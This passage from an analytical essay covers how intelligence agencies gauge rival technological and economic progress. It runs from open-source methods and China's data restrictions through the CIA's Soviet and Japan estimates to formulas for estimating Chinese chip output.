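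If the programme exists, it is unclear whether its officers would mainly gather information. The Post's sources described it as a covert part of a wider campaign of economic warfare. Planners considered putting it under the Pentagon's new Economic Defence Unit, which has invested in oil and mining ventures, but dropped the idea. Former officials doubted that the Pentagon could run it well, because military service records are hard to hide and biometric checks and online traces can expose a false name. Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026) noted that an officer under nonofficial cover can't claim diplomatic immunity after an arrest.

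Spying on Chinese companies is not new. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, said US intelligence agencies had collected information on economically sensitive fields for years, according to the Chinese site 观察者网's *间谍要伪装成商人卧底中国？* (2026). But talking about it openly may endanger real businesspeople. After the CIA's current deputy director spoke publicly in September about Chinese companies as targets, China's Commerce Ministry threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). American executives who visit Chinese suppliers and customers learn a lot legally. If the police suspect some of them of spying, fewer will go, and their hosts will tell them less.

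### Satellite images and public records

High-quality satellite images were once available only to countries with their own satellites. Anyone can now hire a commercial satellite that picks out details about 30 centimetres across. In early 2025 analysts used satellite images to show that China was building a laser fusion research centre larger than the American one, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The images showed the building's size but not whether the lasers would work.

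Analysts can learn more about data centres, because these buildings have to get rid of heat. If an analyst counts enough cooling units on a roof to handle 140 megawatts, the building could run about 100,000 AI chips of the kind in the smuggling example above. That figure is an upper limit, because the owner may have installed spare units and the racks may be half empty or full of older chips.

Public and purchasable records fill in some of what a photograph leaves out.

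| Source | What it can show about a company or laboratory | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Methods a team has tried, its equipment and its partners | Failed attempts, and whether the method works in a factory |
| Patents | Technical problems that the firm is trying to solve | Whether it uses the invention, and know-how that it prefers to keep secret |
| Job advertisements | Skills the firm lacks and sites where it is growing | Whether anyone suitable took the job |
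| Procurement notices | Machines that a state laboratory wants, often with the price and delivery date | Most purchases by private firms |
| Customs records | The number, value and origin of imported machines | Smuggled goods, and often the final user |
| Corporate records | Owners, directors, subsidiaries and sometimes accounts | People who control the firm through someone else's name |
| Purchased commercial data | Ship movements, phone locations or app downloads | Anyone outside the seller's sample |

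Analysts usually need several records to establish what a company is doing. For example, a chipmaker that advertises for engineers who have printed very fine patterns through repeated exposures may only hope to start such work. But if a supplier's accounts also show a large order from the same city, and the chipmaker's engineers publish a paper on misalignment between exposures, the work has probably begun.

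Customs records can even give a rough figure for a plant's capacity. Suppose a plant has imported four lithography machines, each of which exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 60 per cent of the time. Together they make about 430,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the plant can process about 10,800 wafers a month. The AI chip plant in the first section is about that size, so an analyst who did not know the yield could estimate the number of wafers correctly from import records and still be wrong about the output of chips by a factor of 25.

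### China's limits on data

Chinese authorities have restricted many of these records. Jonah Victor, who had been a senior China analyst at the Defense Department, describes the changes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024). He interviewed specialists in government, universities, the press and private firms.

In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an archive of Chinese journals, conference papers, theses and statistical yearbooks. They regained some access in 2024, but some journals related to national security stayed closed. China also limited some foreign access to Wind, a Shanghai database that includes company registrations. Without these registrations, it is harder to find out who owns a firm and how close it is to the state or the Communist Party. A 2021 law restricts transfers of sensitive data abroad, and the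 internet regulator has also told data providers to limit overseas access to patents and procurement documents.

The Chinese government publishes less about its own plans too. The German think tank MERICS found that ministries released 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. Beijing did not publish its latest five-year plan for science and innovation, where analysts could have looked for its ambitions in chips and AI.

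Visits have also become rarer. In 2023, 700 American students went to China, down from 15,000 a year in the early 2010s. That same year, Chinese police questioned staff at an American consulting firm and detained staff at an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds. Such firms sell the kind of research a licensing official needs to find out who is behind a buyer.

Victor expects the restrictions to grow, but he says people are comparing them with the 2000s and early 2010s, when China was unusually open. In the early 1960s, the CIA relied on smuggled newspapers and refugees in Hong Kong to judge how bad conditions in China were. He thinks a massive amount of Chinese material is still available and that the agencies almost certainly underuse it. Better training in how to find it would therefore help even if China kept its databases closed.

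### Do export controls make firms hide their progress?

American export controls may be one reason Chinese chip firms are secretive, since a firm that boasts about a new process gives Washington a reason to cut off its supply of machines or spare parts. In May 2024 China's semiconductor industry association warned people in the industry not to give technical information to journalists or outside consultants, according to American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*.

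The article cites supercomputers as a precedent. The United States imposed controls on the sector in 2015, and Chinese institutions eventually stopped announcing new machines. But in 2016 China still proudly presented Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer. It may take several rounds of controls, or additional pressures, to change what people publish.

Victor is more cautious about the cause. He says the Chinese limits on scientific information "coincided with" the expanded American controls, and he lists several other reasons for secrecy, including Xi Jinping's concern with internal security and the concentration of power around him. China's restrictions on other kinds of information support this view. It has also cut back on publishing court rulings, and for several months it stopped releasing youth unemployment figures, neither of which would help an American official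 restrict chip exports. The industry association's warning is much better evidence because it concerns chips directly, but it doesn't show how much firms would have disclosed otherwise.

American Affairs also predicted that continued pressure would push Chinese AI developers into hiding. But the article noted that AI developers have to show what their models can do because they sell to consumers and businesses, and Chinese laboratories were still publishing model weights in late 2026. They can publish weights without saying which chips they used, so they may conceal their hardware long before they conceal their models.

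The controls could still be worth some loss of information if they slow a rival by several years. But the officials who decide whether to tighten them need to know whether they are working, and the controls discourage the only people who know from telling them.

### Learning from American companies

Some of the people who know most about Chinese chip plants work for American companies. A toolmaker knows which machines it delivered, which spare parts the customer keeps ordering and what its service engineers saw on the factory floor. A chip designer knows which contracts it lost to a Chinese rival and at what price. Officials who lack such knowledge can miss a great deal, as the episode of Nvidia's built-in fuses shows.

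According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers must get through burdensome reviews before they contact people in American industry, because the agencies treat the contact as "foreign intelligence collection". An analyst who wants an engineer to explain a strange figure in a Chinese paper may therefore face rules better suited to recruiting a source than to having a technical conversation. The article calls these constraints "self-imposed and outdated" and argues that agencies should loosen them. It gives no figures for how long approval takes or how often agencies refuse it, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

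The caution dates from the 1970s, when Congress exposed illegal spying on Americans. Later rules limited what agencies could collect at home. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, generally protects companies incorporated in the United States as well as citizens. Agencies may collect information about them only under approved procedures. The order allows agencies to collect public information and information that a company agrees to provide, so an American company could in principle talk voluntarily with an agency about a Chinese competitor. Much of the difficulty seems to come from how lawyers and managers apply the rules.

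Companies have reasons to hesitate before talking to the CIA. A Chinese customer may stop buying from a supplier that does, and the supplier's employees in Shanghai could be arrested. An officer who asks a company about a particular plant also reveals that the government is interested in it.

The information companies do share may also be slanted, because many of them are lobbying over export controls. In 2024 American toolmakers complained that the controls were hurting them and speeding up innovation in China. They may well have been right, but a company that wants looser rules benefits if officials believe Chinese firms can already make the restricted product. Delivery records and service reports are harder to slant than an executive's opinion, but they are becoming scarcer because the United States now licenses American toolmakers to support fewer Chinese plants.

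### From the Foreign Broadcast Information Service to the Open Source Enterprise

The US government began systematic work on open sources in 1941, when it set up a service to monitor foreign radio. The service soon became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service and moved to the CIA after the war. During the Cold War it collected and translated foreign broadcasts, articles and books for the whole government. Scholars and journalists could read many of its translations.

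In 2005 the government turned the service into the Open Source Center, and since 2015 it has been the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Most of its work is no longer public and can be read only on government-approved computers, as Cheng complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* (2020). An article in War on the Rocks also calls for the government to publish translations again, especially of Chinese military writing. Without public access, engineers outside the government can't check the translation of a chip paper for mistakes.

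Open-source work is also split across agencies. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency each have an organisation for it, and The Cipher Brief's *The Future of U.S. Intelligence* suggests merging the two organisations. The CIA (2024) devoted a special issue of its journal to open-source work, and one article in it argued for a separate open-source agency.

Secret material tends to carry more prestige than public sources, partly for good reasons. Managers' emails to each other are less likely than a company's press releases to be written to impress outsiders. Officials can also read the newspapers themselves, so they turn to intelligence agencies for what they can't get elsewhere. But secret reports are also expensive to obtain, and people sometimes die getting them, which makes it hard to set one aside in favour of a trade magazine.

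A report can be secret and still not answer the question. An intercepted conversation in which a minister praises a chip plant is weaker evidence of its output than a supplier's published sales figures. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* argues that information was scarce and valuable during the Cold War but is now cheap, so agencies have to spend their money on processing and understanding it.

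DeepSeek shows what public sources can offer. Chinese media had profiled it since 2023, the year it was founded, and described its ambitions and large new offices. The Cipher Brief adds that its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing costs. An analyst who followed these sources could have put DeepSeek on a list of companies to watch. However, many Chinese start-ups get flattering press coverage, and the profiles alone would not have shown which would succeed. SemiAnalysis had already written several times about DeepSeek's capabilities, and such technical assessments would have helped more.

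### When public sources are not enough

Anyone who knows that foreign analysts read a source can plant misleading information in it. For example, a company can publish a paper that makes an abandoned method look promising. Official statistics may also be misleading. China reported economic growth of 5 per cent for 2023, but one sceptical consulting firm estimated about 1.5 per cent.

Public sources can also disappear once people use them. In 2023 China specialists criticised two Washington think tanks for citing Chinese sources that Beijing then restricted. Victor suggests that the agencies protect some public sources much as they protect secret ones. That would keep the sources open longer, but it would hide more material from the engineers and scholars who could check it. As a compromise, the agencies could publish translations of ordinary trade journals and restrict only the few sources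 that China would probably close.

Victor distinguishes secrets, such as the design of a weapon, from "mysteries", such as the prospects of an economy or the intentions of a leader, which have no concrete answer to find. He thinks public material rarely reveals secrets but usually provides the basic evidence for assessing mysteries. Yield is a secret, because the exact figure exists in a file. So is the performance of an AI model that a laboratory has trained but not released. The laboratory's papers and earlier models would allow an informed guess, but confirming the result before release would require a source inside the laboratory or access to its communications.

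Intentions fall between the two. Analysts may learn from a published plan that Beijing wants its own lithography machines, but not whether its leaders would keep paying for them after five years of failure. The leaders may not have decided yet, but an agent close to the decision could at least report what they were arguing about.

Mulligan expects agents of this kind to become more valuable as AI makes other collection cheap. He compares intelligence to betting on horses. Statistical models once gave a few gamblers a large advantage, but now that every serious gambler has them, the remaining edge comes from things the models miss, such as a subtle injury. Similarly, if every country can buy good satellite images and sort millions of documents, a well-placed agent may be a country's only source of information that its rivals lack. This argument is sound, but it leaves out how hard agents are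 to get. AI also helps China find agents, so the CIA could end up with fewer of them even as each one became more useful.

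## Estimating a rival economy: the CIA's record on the Soviet Union and Japan

For four decades the CIA estimated how much the Soviet Union produced, how fast its output was growing and how much of it went to the armed forces. The agency has since declassified hundreds of the resulting studies, so outsiders can compare what its analysts wrote with what happened, which they can't yet do for China.

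In the early 1950s, about two-thirds of the economic and geographic analysts in the CIA's research office worked on the Soviet Union, according to James Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. The effort later shrank. Eight or nine people followed the Soviet bloc's chemical industries in the 1950s, but only two did in the 1980s. Noren worked on the estimates himself, so his history is well informed but partly a defence of his own work.

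### How the CIA measured Soviet output

Moscow published few useful economic statistics, and Soviet managers had reasons to inflate them. Even honest counts could mislead. In *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018), Long repeats an example from two former Pentagon officials, Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky. Soviet glassmakers, whose targets were set in square metres, met them by making the glass thinner, so more of it broke.

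CIA analysts built their own accounts of the Soviet economy. They gathered figures for physical output, such as tonnes of coal and numbers of tractors, from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers, and added information from secret sources. To combine different goods into one total they needed prices, but Soviet planners set prices with little regard to cost. The analysts therefore adjusted the official prices by subtracting taxes, adding subsidies and including a charge for the use of capital. For 1970 the CIA put gross national product (GNP, the total value of a country's output) at 381 billion roubles in official prices and 340 billion after these adjustments. Analysts estimated growth separately for industry, agriculture, transport and other sectors, then combined the results.

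Finally, analysts compared the total with American GNP. The official exchange rate was useless for this, so they worked out what similar goods cost in roubles in the Soviet Union and in dollars in the United States. The agency even bought Soviet products and asked American manufacturers to appraise them.

The result of the comparison depends on whose prices the analyst uses, so there is no single right answer. A hypothetical example with two products shows why.

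| | Soviet output | US output | Price in dollars | Price in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Computers | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |

At dollar prices the Soviet Union produces 110 and the United States 200, so the Soviet economy is 55 per cent of the American one. At rouble prices the totals are 200 and 1,100, and the Soviet share drops to 18 per cent. Computers are scarce in the Soviet Union and therefore expensive there, and the United States makes a lot of them. Economists call this the index-number problem. The CIA's usual compromise was the geometric mean of the two results:

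$$\sqrt{\frac{110}{200} \times \frac{200}{1100}} \approx 0.32$$

The dollar and rouble comparisons are each easier to interpret than their geometric mean. The dollar comparison roughly measures how well each country could produce the Soviet mix of goods, and the rouble comparison how well each could produce the American mix. The geometric mean measures neither, and a committee that reviewed the CIA's work for the House Intelligence Committee called such averages meaningless.

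For 1955 the CIA estimated Soviet GNP at 53 per cent of American GNP in dollars and 27 per cent in roubles, a gap almost as wide as in the invented case. The geometric mean was 38 per cent. Later papers gave 60 per cent for 1976 and 55 per cent for 1983. Part of the rise since 1955 came from new price comparisons rather than Soviet growth. In 1966, after analysts made larger deductions for the poor quality of Soviet goods, the CIA judged that Soviet GNP in 1964 had been "considerably less than half" of American GNP.

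The comparisons remained weakest in accounting for the quality of goods. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, a CIA economist on a temporary posting in Moscow, went out to see firsthand how ordinary Russians lived. She came back convinced that the agency's price ratios overstated Soviet living standards much more than she had thought. Later papers warned that the comparisons were an upper limit, but most people remembered the number without the warning.

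Noren thinks realistic corrections would lower a ratio of 50 per cent to no less than 40. Charles Wolf, an economist at the research organisation RAND, put the true figure at 30 at most. If 30 and 40 per cent are the ends of a reasonable range, the CIA overestimated the Soviet economy by between a quarter and two-thirds. Congressional auditors at GAO recommended in *Soviet Economy* (1991) that the CIA publish a range instead of a single figure. They later closed the recommendation because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

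### The cost of Soviet defence

The Soviet government published one figure for defence spending, and it was plainly false. So the CIA made its own estimate by counting men, missiles and aircraft and pricing each item in dollars and in roubles. Satellites helped with the counting but could not show what it cost a Soviet factory to build a tank.

Until 1976 the CIA thought that defence took 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet GNP. That year, after receiving what it called an unusually large body of new information, it raised the share to 11 to 13 per cent. Its estimate of defence spending in 1975 rose from 34 billion roubles to between 55 and 60 billion. About 90 per cent of the increase came from new information about prices, from which analysts learned that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than they had believed.

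Although a general planning for war could ignore the revision, it mattered to officials trying to judge how long Moscow could afford the competition, because the same forces now appeared to cost the country nearly twice as much. It also damaged trust in the estimates. A Senate staff member told a CIA advisory panel that senators were complaining about such large shifts.

Many people thought the new share was still too low. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the early 1980s, later wrote that he had "believed instinctively" in a figure between 25 and 40 per cent. The Russian historian Irina Bystrova put the military-industrial complex at about a quarter of the economy in the 1980s. In 1986 the CIA itself estimated 16 to 18 per cent for the late 1970s and early 1980s, after adding costs such as aid to Soviet allies. These figures use different definitions, so the gap between them isn't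 purely due to error.

A second mistake may have mattered more. Until 1982 the CIA kept reporting that total Soviet defence spending was rising by 4 to 5 per cent a year, although Soviet purchases of weapons had stopped growing in about 1975. It published the correction in 1983, after resistance from its own senior managers and from the Pentagon, which was then in the middle of a large build-up.

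The Pentagon had been eager for the CIA's dollar estimates of Soviet forces. William Kaufmann, who advised several defence secretaries, said that from 1973 or 1974 he relied on them to argue for bigger American budgets. When Gates tried to abolish the estimates in the early 1980s, the Pentagon and Congress made the CIA bring them back. Interest faded later in the decade, once the estimates showed Soviet spending falling, and the CIA dropped them.

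### Whether the CIA missed the Soviet decline

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the best-known critic of this work, wanted to abolish the CIA. He wrote that it had misled presidents for thirty years about the size and growth of the Soviet economy, which he said it had estimated at roughly three times its actual size. By his account, the United States went into debt in the 1980s to arm itself against a country that was already collapsing from within.

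Moynihan was wrong about growth. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) shows that the CIA feared in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union might catch up, but soon changed its mind. In January 1964 the agency announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in 1962 and 1963, from between 6 and 10 per cent in the 1950s. President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to Europe to brief the allies. The CIA had been describing a slowdown for more than a decade before it issued the gloomy reports of the late 1970s that its defenders often cite.

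The CIA's economists also concluded that the Soviet slowdown would probably last. In a typical calculation, 1 per cent more labour raised output by 0.75 per cent, and 1 per cent more capital raised it by 0.25 per cent. If labour grew by 2 per cent and capital by 10 per cent, output would grow by 4 per cent, and the economists attributed any growth above that to higher productivity. In Soviet industry, productivity growth fell from nearly 5 per cent a year between 1954 and 1960 to about 2 per cent between 1961 and 1963. A 1977 CIA study found that productivity in the whole economy was falling by the early 1970s. Fixing this would require loosening the central planning on which the party's power rested, because building more factories would not raise productivity.

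These warnings reached the White House. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter received a memo saying that long-term economic problems might begin to affect Soviet foreign policy, and he wrote "may be most important of all" in the margin. In 1985 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an economic "basket case" in his diary.

A CIA director's memory is weak evidence of what his agency wrote, and Stansfield Turner, who held the post under Carter, later seemed to forget even his own testimony. In 1991 he wrote that neither he nor the agency's analysts had concluded that "something had to give". But in 1979 he had told Congress that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give". Long discusses how to reconcile the two statements. Marshall and Shulsky argue that the CIA's figures never conveyed a sense of crisis, whatever words went with them.

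The critics have a better case against the CIA's forecasts. In a July 1984 paper, the agency judged it unlikely that the slowdown would lead by 1990 to widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or a leadership with very different foreign policy aims. Noren concedes that most of the paper's predictions were wrong. They would have been hard to get right, since the outcome depended on the choices of Mikhail Gorbachev, who was not yet in power, and on whether his reforms would work.

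The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy grew by nearly 2 per cent a year from 1980 to 1985. The Swedish economist Anders Åslund argued that if this were right, Gorbachev's urgency about reform would make no sense. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis in the second half of the 1980s, quotes this argument in *The Tyrannical Numbers* to rebut it. He wants readers to judge the agency by its whole description of the country rather than its GNP figures.

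That is fair, but the growth figures are doubtful. Noren calls the CIA's forecasts remarkably accurate, but notes that he is comparing them with the CIA's own later estimates of growth. A method that counted shoddy goods as good ones would distort both the forecasts and the later estimates. Wolf thought the agency overstated growth by at least a couple of percentage points, which would leave almost no growth in the early 1980s. The downward trend is more reliable than the level, because the distortion was much the same every year.

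Åslund also explained why the estimates stayed high. A specialist could give a conventional figure, which was bound to be too high but could be defended with hard data, or a more realistic one, which rested on personal judgement and was easy to attack. Émigrés offered plenty of evidence for the more realistic figures, but Abraham Becker, another RAND economist, thought American specialists had been too distrustful to use it.

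If CIA errors led America to overspend on defence, as Moynihan claimed, the failure to notice that Soviet weapons purchases had levelled off is more likely to blame than the overestimate of Soviet GNP. That overestimate made the Soviet defence burden look lighter than it was, but Pentagon officials argued for money by pointing to the size and growth of Soviet forces.

### The Soviet lag in computers

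National output is a poor guide to whether a country can make a good microprocessor, so CIA analysts also assessed Soviet technology product by product. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Product | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
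| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

The analysts relied heavily on Soviet catalogues and technical literature, but they also had some chips. An American company examined one in 1978 and concluded that Soviet engineers could design a microprocessor without copying. Many Soviet processors were split across several chips, even types that Western makers always put on one because that was cheaper and more reliable. The analysts had no yield figures, but they took these designs as a sign that Soviet factories had trouble making the more demanding single chip.

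Delivery dates show when a country first made a working product, not how many it made or how good they were. The paper acknowledged this and said that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be 60,000 to 600,000. Gorbachev's science adviser, Roald Sagdeev, later put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

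A computer-memory plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how far output can fall short of capacity. A Japanese firm built the plant to make a type of memory from magnetically coated wire, and handed it over in December 1976. It was supposed to produce 120 million bits of memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity for that period, apparently because of poor-quality Soviet metals.

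### The Farewell documents

In July 1981 President François Mitterrand told Reagan that French intelligence had a source inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service. The source, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, was an engineer who evaluated stolen Western technology. He photographed some 4,000 documents about the programme that collected it. The documents included the names of more than 200 KGB officers collecting technology in Western countries and over 100 leads to their recruits. A commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry helped draw up the lists of technology to collect, and the collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests.

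Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy in the White House, writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that in the early 1970s American intelligence had no collection requirements on the subject and hardly any sources. He and a few colleagues noticed odd incidents. For example, senior managers of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, and three days before they arrived they asked to see nearly every American maker of chips and computers. When Weiss's group asked intelligence officials to look into a possible pattern, the replies included "no requirements and no interest".

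After the documents arrived, technology transfer very quickly became a top priority. The CIA set up a centre to study it, and allied countries expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss also says that he persuaded William Casey, the CIA's director, to feed the Soviet collectors faulty goods, and that flawed chips and turbines ended up in military equipment and on a gas pipeline. Long says only that the United States "allegedly" did this. Weiss was taking credit for his own idea, so his account is not sufficient evidence of the sabotage.

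It is also uncertain how much the thefts helped. A 1985 Pentagon white paper estimated that Western technology saved Moscow about 500 million roubles a year, according to a press report, *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*. That is less than 1 per cent of what the CIA thought the Soviet Union had spent on defence in 1975. The effect was much larger in particular fields. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits, and that it might have been 18 or 19 years behind without Western help. The second figure is a guess about what would have happened, but it fits the agency's general view that foreign machines transformed a few priority industries and did little for the rest.

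### Japan: an ally's chip industry

In the 1980s Washington began to worry about Japan, an ally that was making better chips than the United States. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips from both countries, reported that the Japanese ones failed far less often. Intel stopped making DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 1985. A year later Japanese companies overtook American ones in worldwide chip sales.

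The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, made this a security question in a February 1987 report on the military's dependence on semiconductors. It argued that American forces relied on better electronics to offset larger enemy numbers, and that better electronics required leadership in chips. To stay ahead, a country had to make chips in large volumes, which only the commercial market was big enough to support. American firms were losing that market, so American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips.

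The link between volume and quality was sound. In its 1985 paper on Soviet computers, the CIA noted that American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to large production runs, which quickly expose the steps that ruin chips. This also explained why the Soviet Union was stuck and Japan was pulling ahead.

The board recommended that government and industry share the cost of an institute for chip manufacturing. The report was not impartial, since American chipmakers stood to gain from this and people from industry helped write it. Later in 1987, companies founded Sematech, a research consortium to which the Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year. American firms regained the lead in worldwide chip sales by 1993, partly because of microprocessors and partly because South Korean companies took memory-chip business from Japan. Economists still disagree about how much Sematech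 helped. Some thirty years later, the United States did come to depend on foreign factories for its most advanced chips, though in Taiwan rather than Japan.

The intelligence agencies had trouble finding a role because most of the facts were available from customers, trade journals and the companies themselves. Japanese firms also mattered to traditional security work, since one of them and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it make quieter submarines. But that sale became known because an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it.

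The Defense Intelligence Agency had a more ambitious project, called Socrates, which the physicist Michael Sekora founded in 1983. It was meant to find out why American industry was losing ground and to use intelligence of every kind to track technology around the world. Socrates lost its funding in 1990 under President George H. W. Bush, whose administration disliked anything that resembled industrial policy.

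Most of the larger claims about Socrates rest on Sekora alone. He says the project found that American firms had declined because they planned around finance while their rivals planned around technology. He also says that its methods could map the world's technology well enough to guide both companies and government, and that Reagan intended to make the project a permanent body. Sekora later promoted the same methods as a consultant, which gave him a reason to make the project look important. A dated forecast from the 1980s about a particular Japanese industry would help test his claims, but they don't include one.

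Fear of Japan could also distort analysis. In 1991 a draft study called *Japan 2000*, which the CIA had paid the Rochester Institute of Technology to organise, portrayed the Japanese as amoral and bent on economic domination. The agency distanced itself from the draft when it became public. By then Japan's stock market had crashed, and the country was entering a decade of weak growth.

### What carries over to China

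The index-number problem still affects comparisons with China. According to International Monetary Fund figures for 2025, China's economy was a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but about a third larger after adjusting for China's lower prices. The adjusted figure is the better guide to what Beijing can buy at home, such as construction work or soldiers' time, while the unadjusted one is the better guide to what it can afford from abroad, such as lithography machines.

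Analysts of China have more evidence than their predecessors did. They can buy Chinese phones and cars, and the prices foreign customers pay show how good these products are. Banks and consultancies also study the country closely, although Long warns that many of their experts have money at stake there.

China is probably better at absorbing foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Joseph Berliner, an economist who studied Soviet industry, wrote in 1973 that technical knowledge travels through publications, products and people. People are the most effective of the three and publications the least, and the Soviet Union relied mostly on publications. Chinese companies employ many engineers who trained or worked abroad, and they compete with one another for customers. If such a company had taken over the Yerevan plant, it would have been much more likely to find better metal. The Soviet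 comparison fits chipmaking better than the rest of China's economy, because American export controls cut Chinese chipmakers off from some machines and the engineers who service them.

The CIA's forecasts of Soviet oil production may be the most useful warning. In March 1977 the agency predicted that output would peak by the early 1980s at the latest, at no more than 600 million tonnes a year, and then drop sharply. Its analysts were right that water was flooding the wells and that reserves were running down. But they underestimated the reserves, and they didn't expect Moscow to move so much money to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Production reached 616 million tonnes in 1983 and, after a dip, 624 million in 1987. An analyst who correctly lists a Chinese chip plant's problems could likewise underestimate its future output, because Beijing may be willing to spend far more on fixing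 them than any private owner would.

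## Measuring foreign progress in semiconductors

When someone says that China can make an advanced chip, they may mean that a Chinese factory has produced one that works, that it gets a decent yield, that it can fill millions of orders, or that it could keep making the chips without foreign machines. These are separate achievements, and each leaves different evidence.

A single sample bought in a shop can show that a factory made a working chip, but outsiders usually have to infer the factory's yield (the share of its chips that work) from indirect evidence. Analysts estimate volume from the machines a factory owns and the products its customers sell. A finished chip contains almost no evidence of which company's machine etched it, so identifying a factory's tool suppliers requires export licences, delivery records and service reports.

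Low yield makes each good chip more expensive, but a high cost doesn't prove that output will stay low. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a report from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), estimated that making 5-nanometre chips without EUV machines would raise the cost of processing a wafer by about 20 per cent, not counting any loss of yield. That increase might deter a private company, but Beijing can afford it.

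### How a laboratory takes a chip apart

The Canadian company TechInsights buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells what it learns. According to the description of one of its studies, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*, technicians open the product and X-ray the packaged chip to see how its parts connect. They photograph the die, the piece of silicon inside the package. Then they cut slices thin enough for an electron beam to pass through, so they can see individual transistors. They also test which chemical elements each layer contains.

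The slices also let them measure pitches, the distances between features that repeat across the chip. According to Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, the three that matter most are the spacings of the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current), the gates that switch the current on and off, and the wires in the second layer of metal. Each factory has its own combination of spacings, shapes and materials, so a laboratory that has opened many chips can usually tell who made a new chip.

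Naming the process node is harder. The chip in the TechInsights study came from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Jones notes that its gates and second-layer wires had the same spacing as those in the 10-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, but its fins were further apart. An engineer could reasonably call it a 10-nanometre chip. The label hardly mattered for American policy, because the export rules at the time were meant to keep SMIC from making chips at 10 nanometres or below.

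Comparing many copies of the same chip can also give a clue to the factory's yield. If a factory struggles to make good chips, its customer may accept marginal ones, and phones of the same model will then differ in speed and power use. Patel and colleagues read Chinese forums where owners compared their Huawei phones and found little variation, which they took as a sign of good yield, though they admitted that nobody had tested many phones under controlled conditions.

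### A formula for output

An estimate of output starts with a simple product:

$$G = W \times N \times Y$$

*G* is the number of good dies, *W* the number of wafers, *N* the number of dies that fit on a wafer and *Y* the yield. An AI processor may need two dies, and it also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside the processor. A packaging plant joins all these parts and ruins some of them in the process. The number of finished processors is therefore

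$$F = S \times \min\left(\frac{G}{k},\ \frac{M}{m},\ P\right)$$

where *k* is the number of dies in each processor, *M* the supply of memory stacks, *m* the number of stacks each processor needs, *P* the number of processors the packaging plant can assemble and *S* the share that survive assembly.

A hypothetical factory processes 1,000 wafers a month, with 80 large dies on each. At a yield of 30 per cent, it makes 288,000 good dies a year, enough for 144,000 two-die processors if none fail in packaging. At 60 per cent, it makes enough for 288,000 processors. But if the company can get memory for only 150,000, doubling the yield adds just 6,000 processors to its annual output.

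Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's monthly wafer output from its number of lithography machines, much as in the earlier example with customs records. They had heard that SMIC's first 7-nanometre factory would have 15 advanced machines by mid-2024. They assumed that each machine could expose 165 wafers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 exposures. Running day and night, the machines could then process about 30,000 wafers a month. In early 2025, sources told CSIS that the real figure was 20,000, and that SMIC was short of American tools for etching, coating and inspecting wafers rather than lithography machines. The estimate was a sound upper limit for lithography, but the shortage of other tools kept production below it.

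### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. But CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* reports, citing industry sources, that factories use mostly the same machines to make older chips. Suppliers could therefore truthfully write on their licence applications that a tool had other uses, and officials often approved the applications. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

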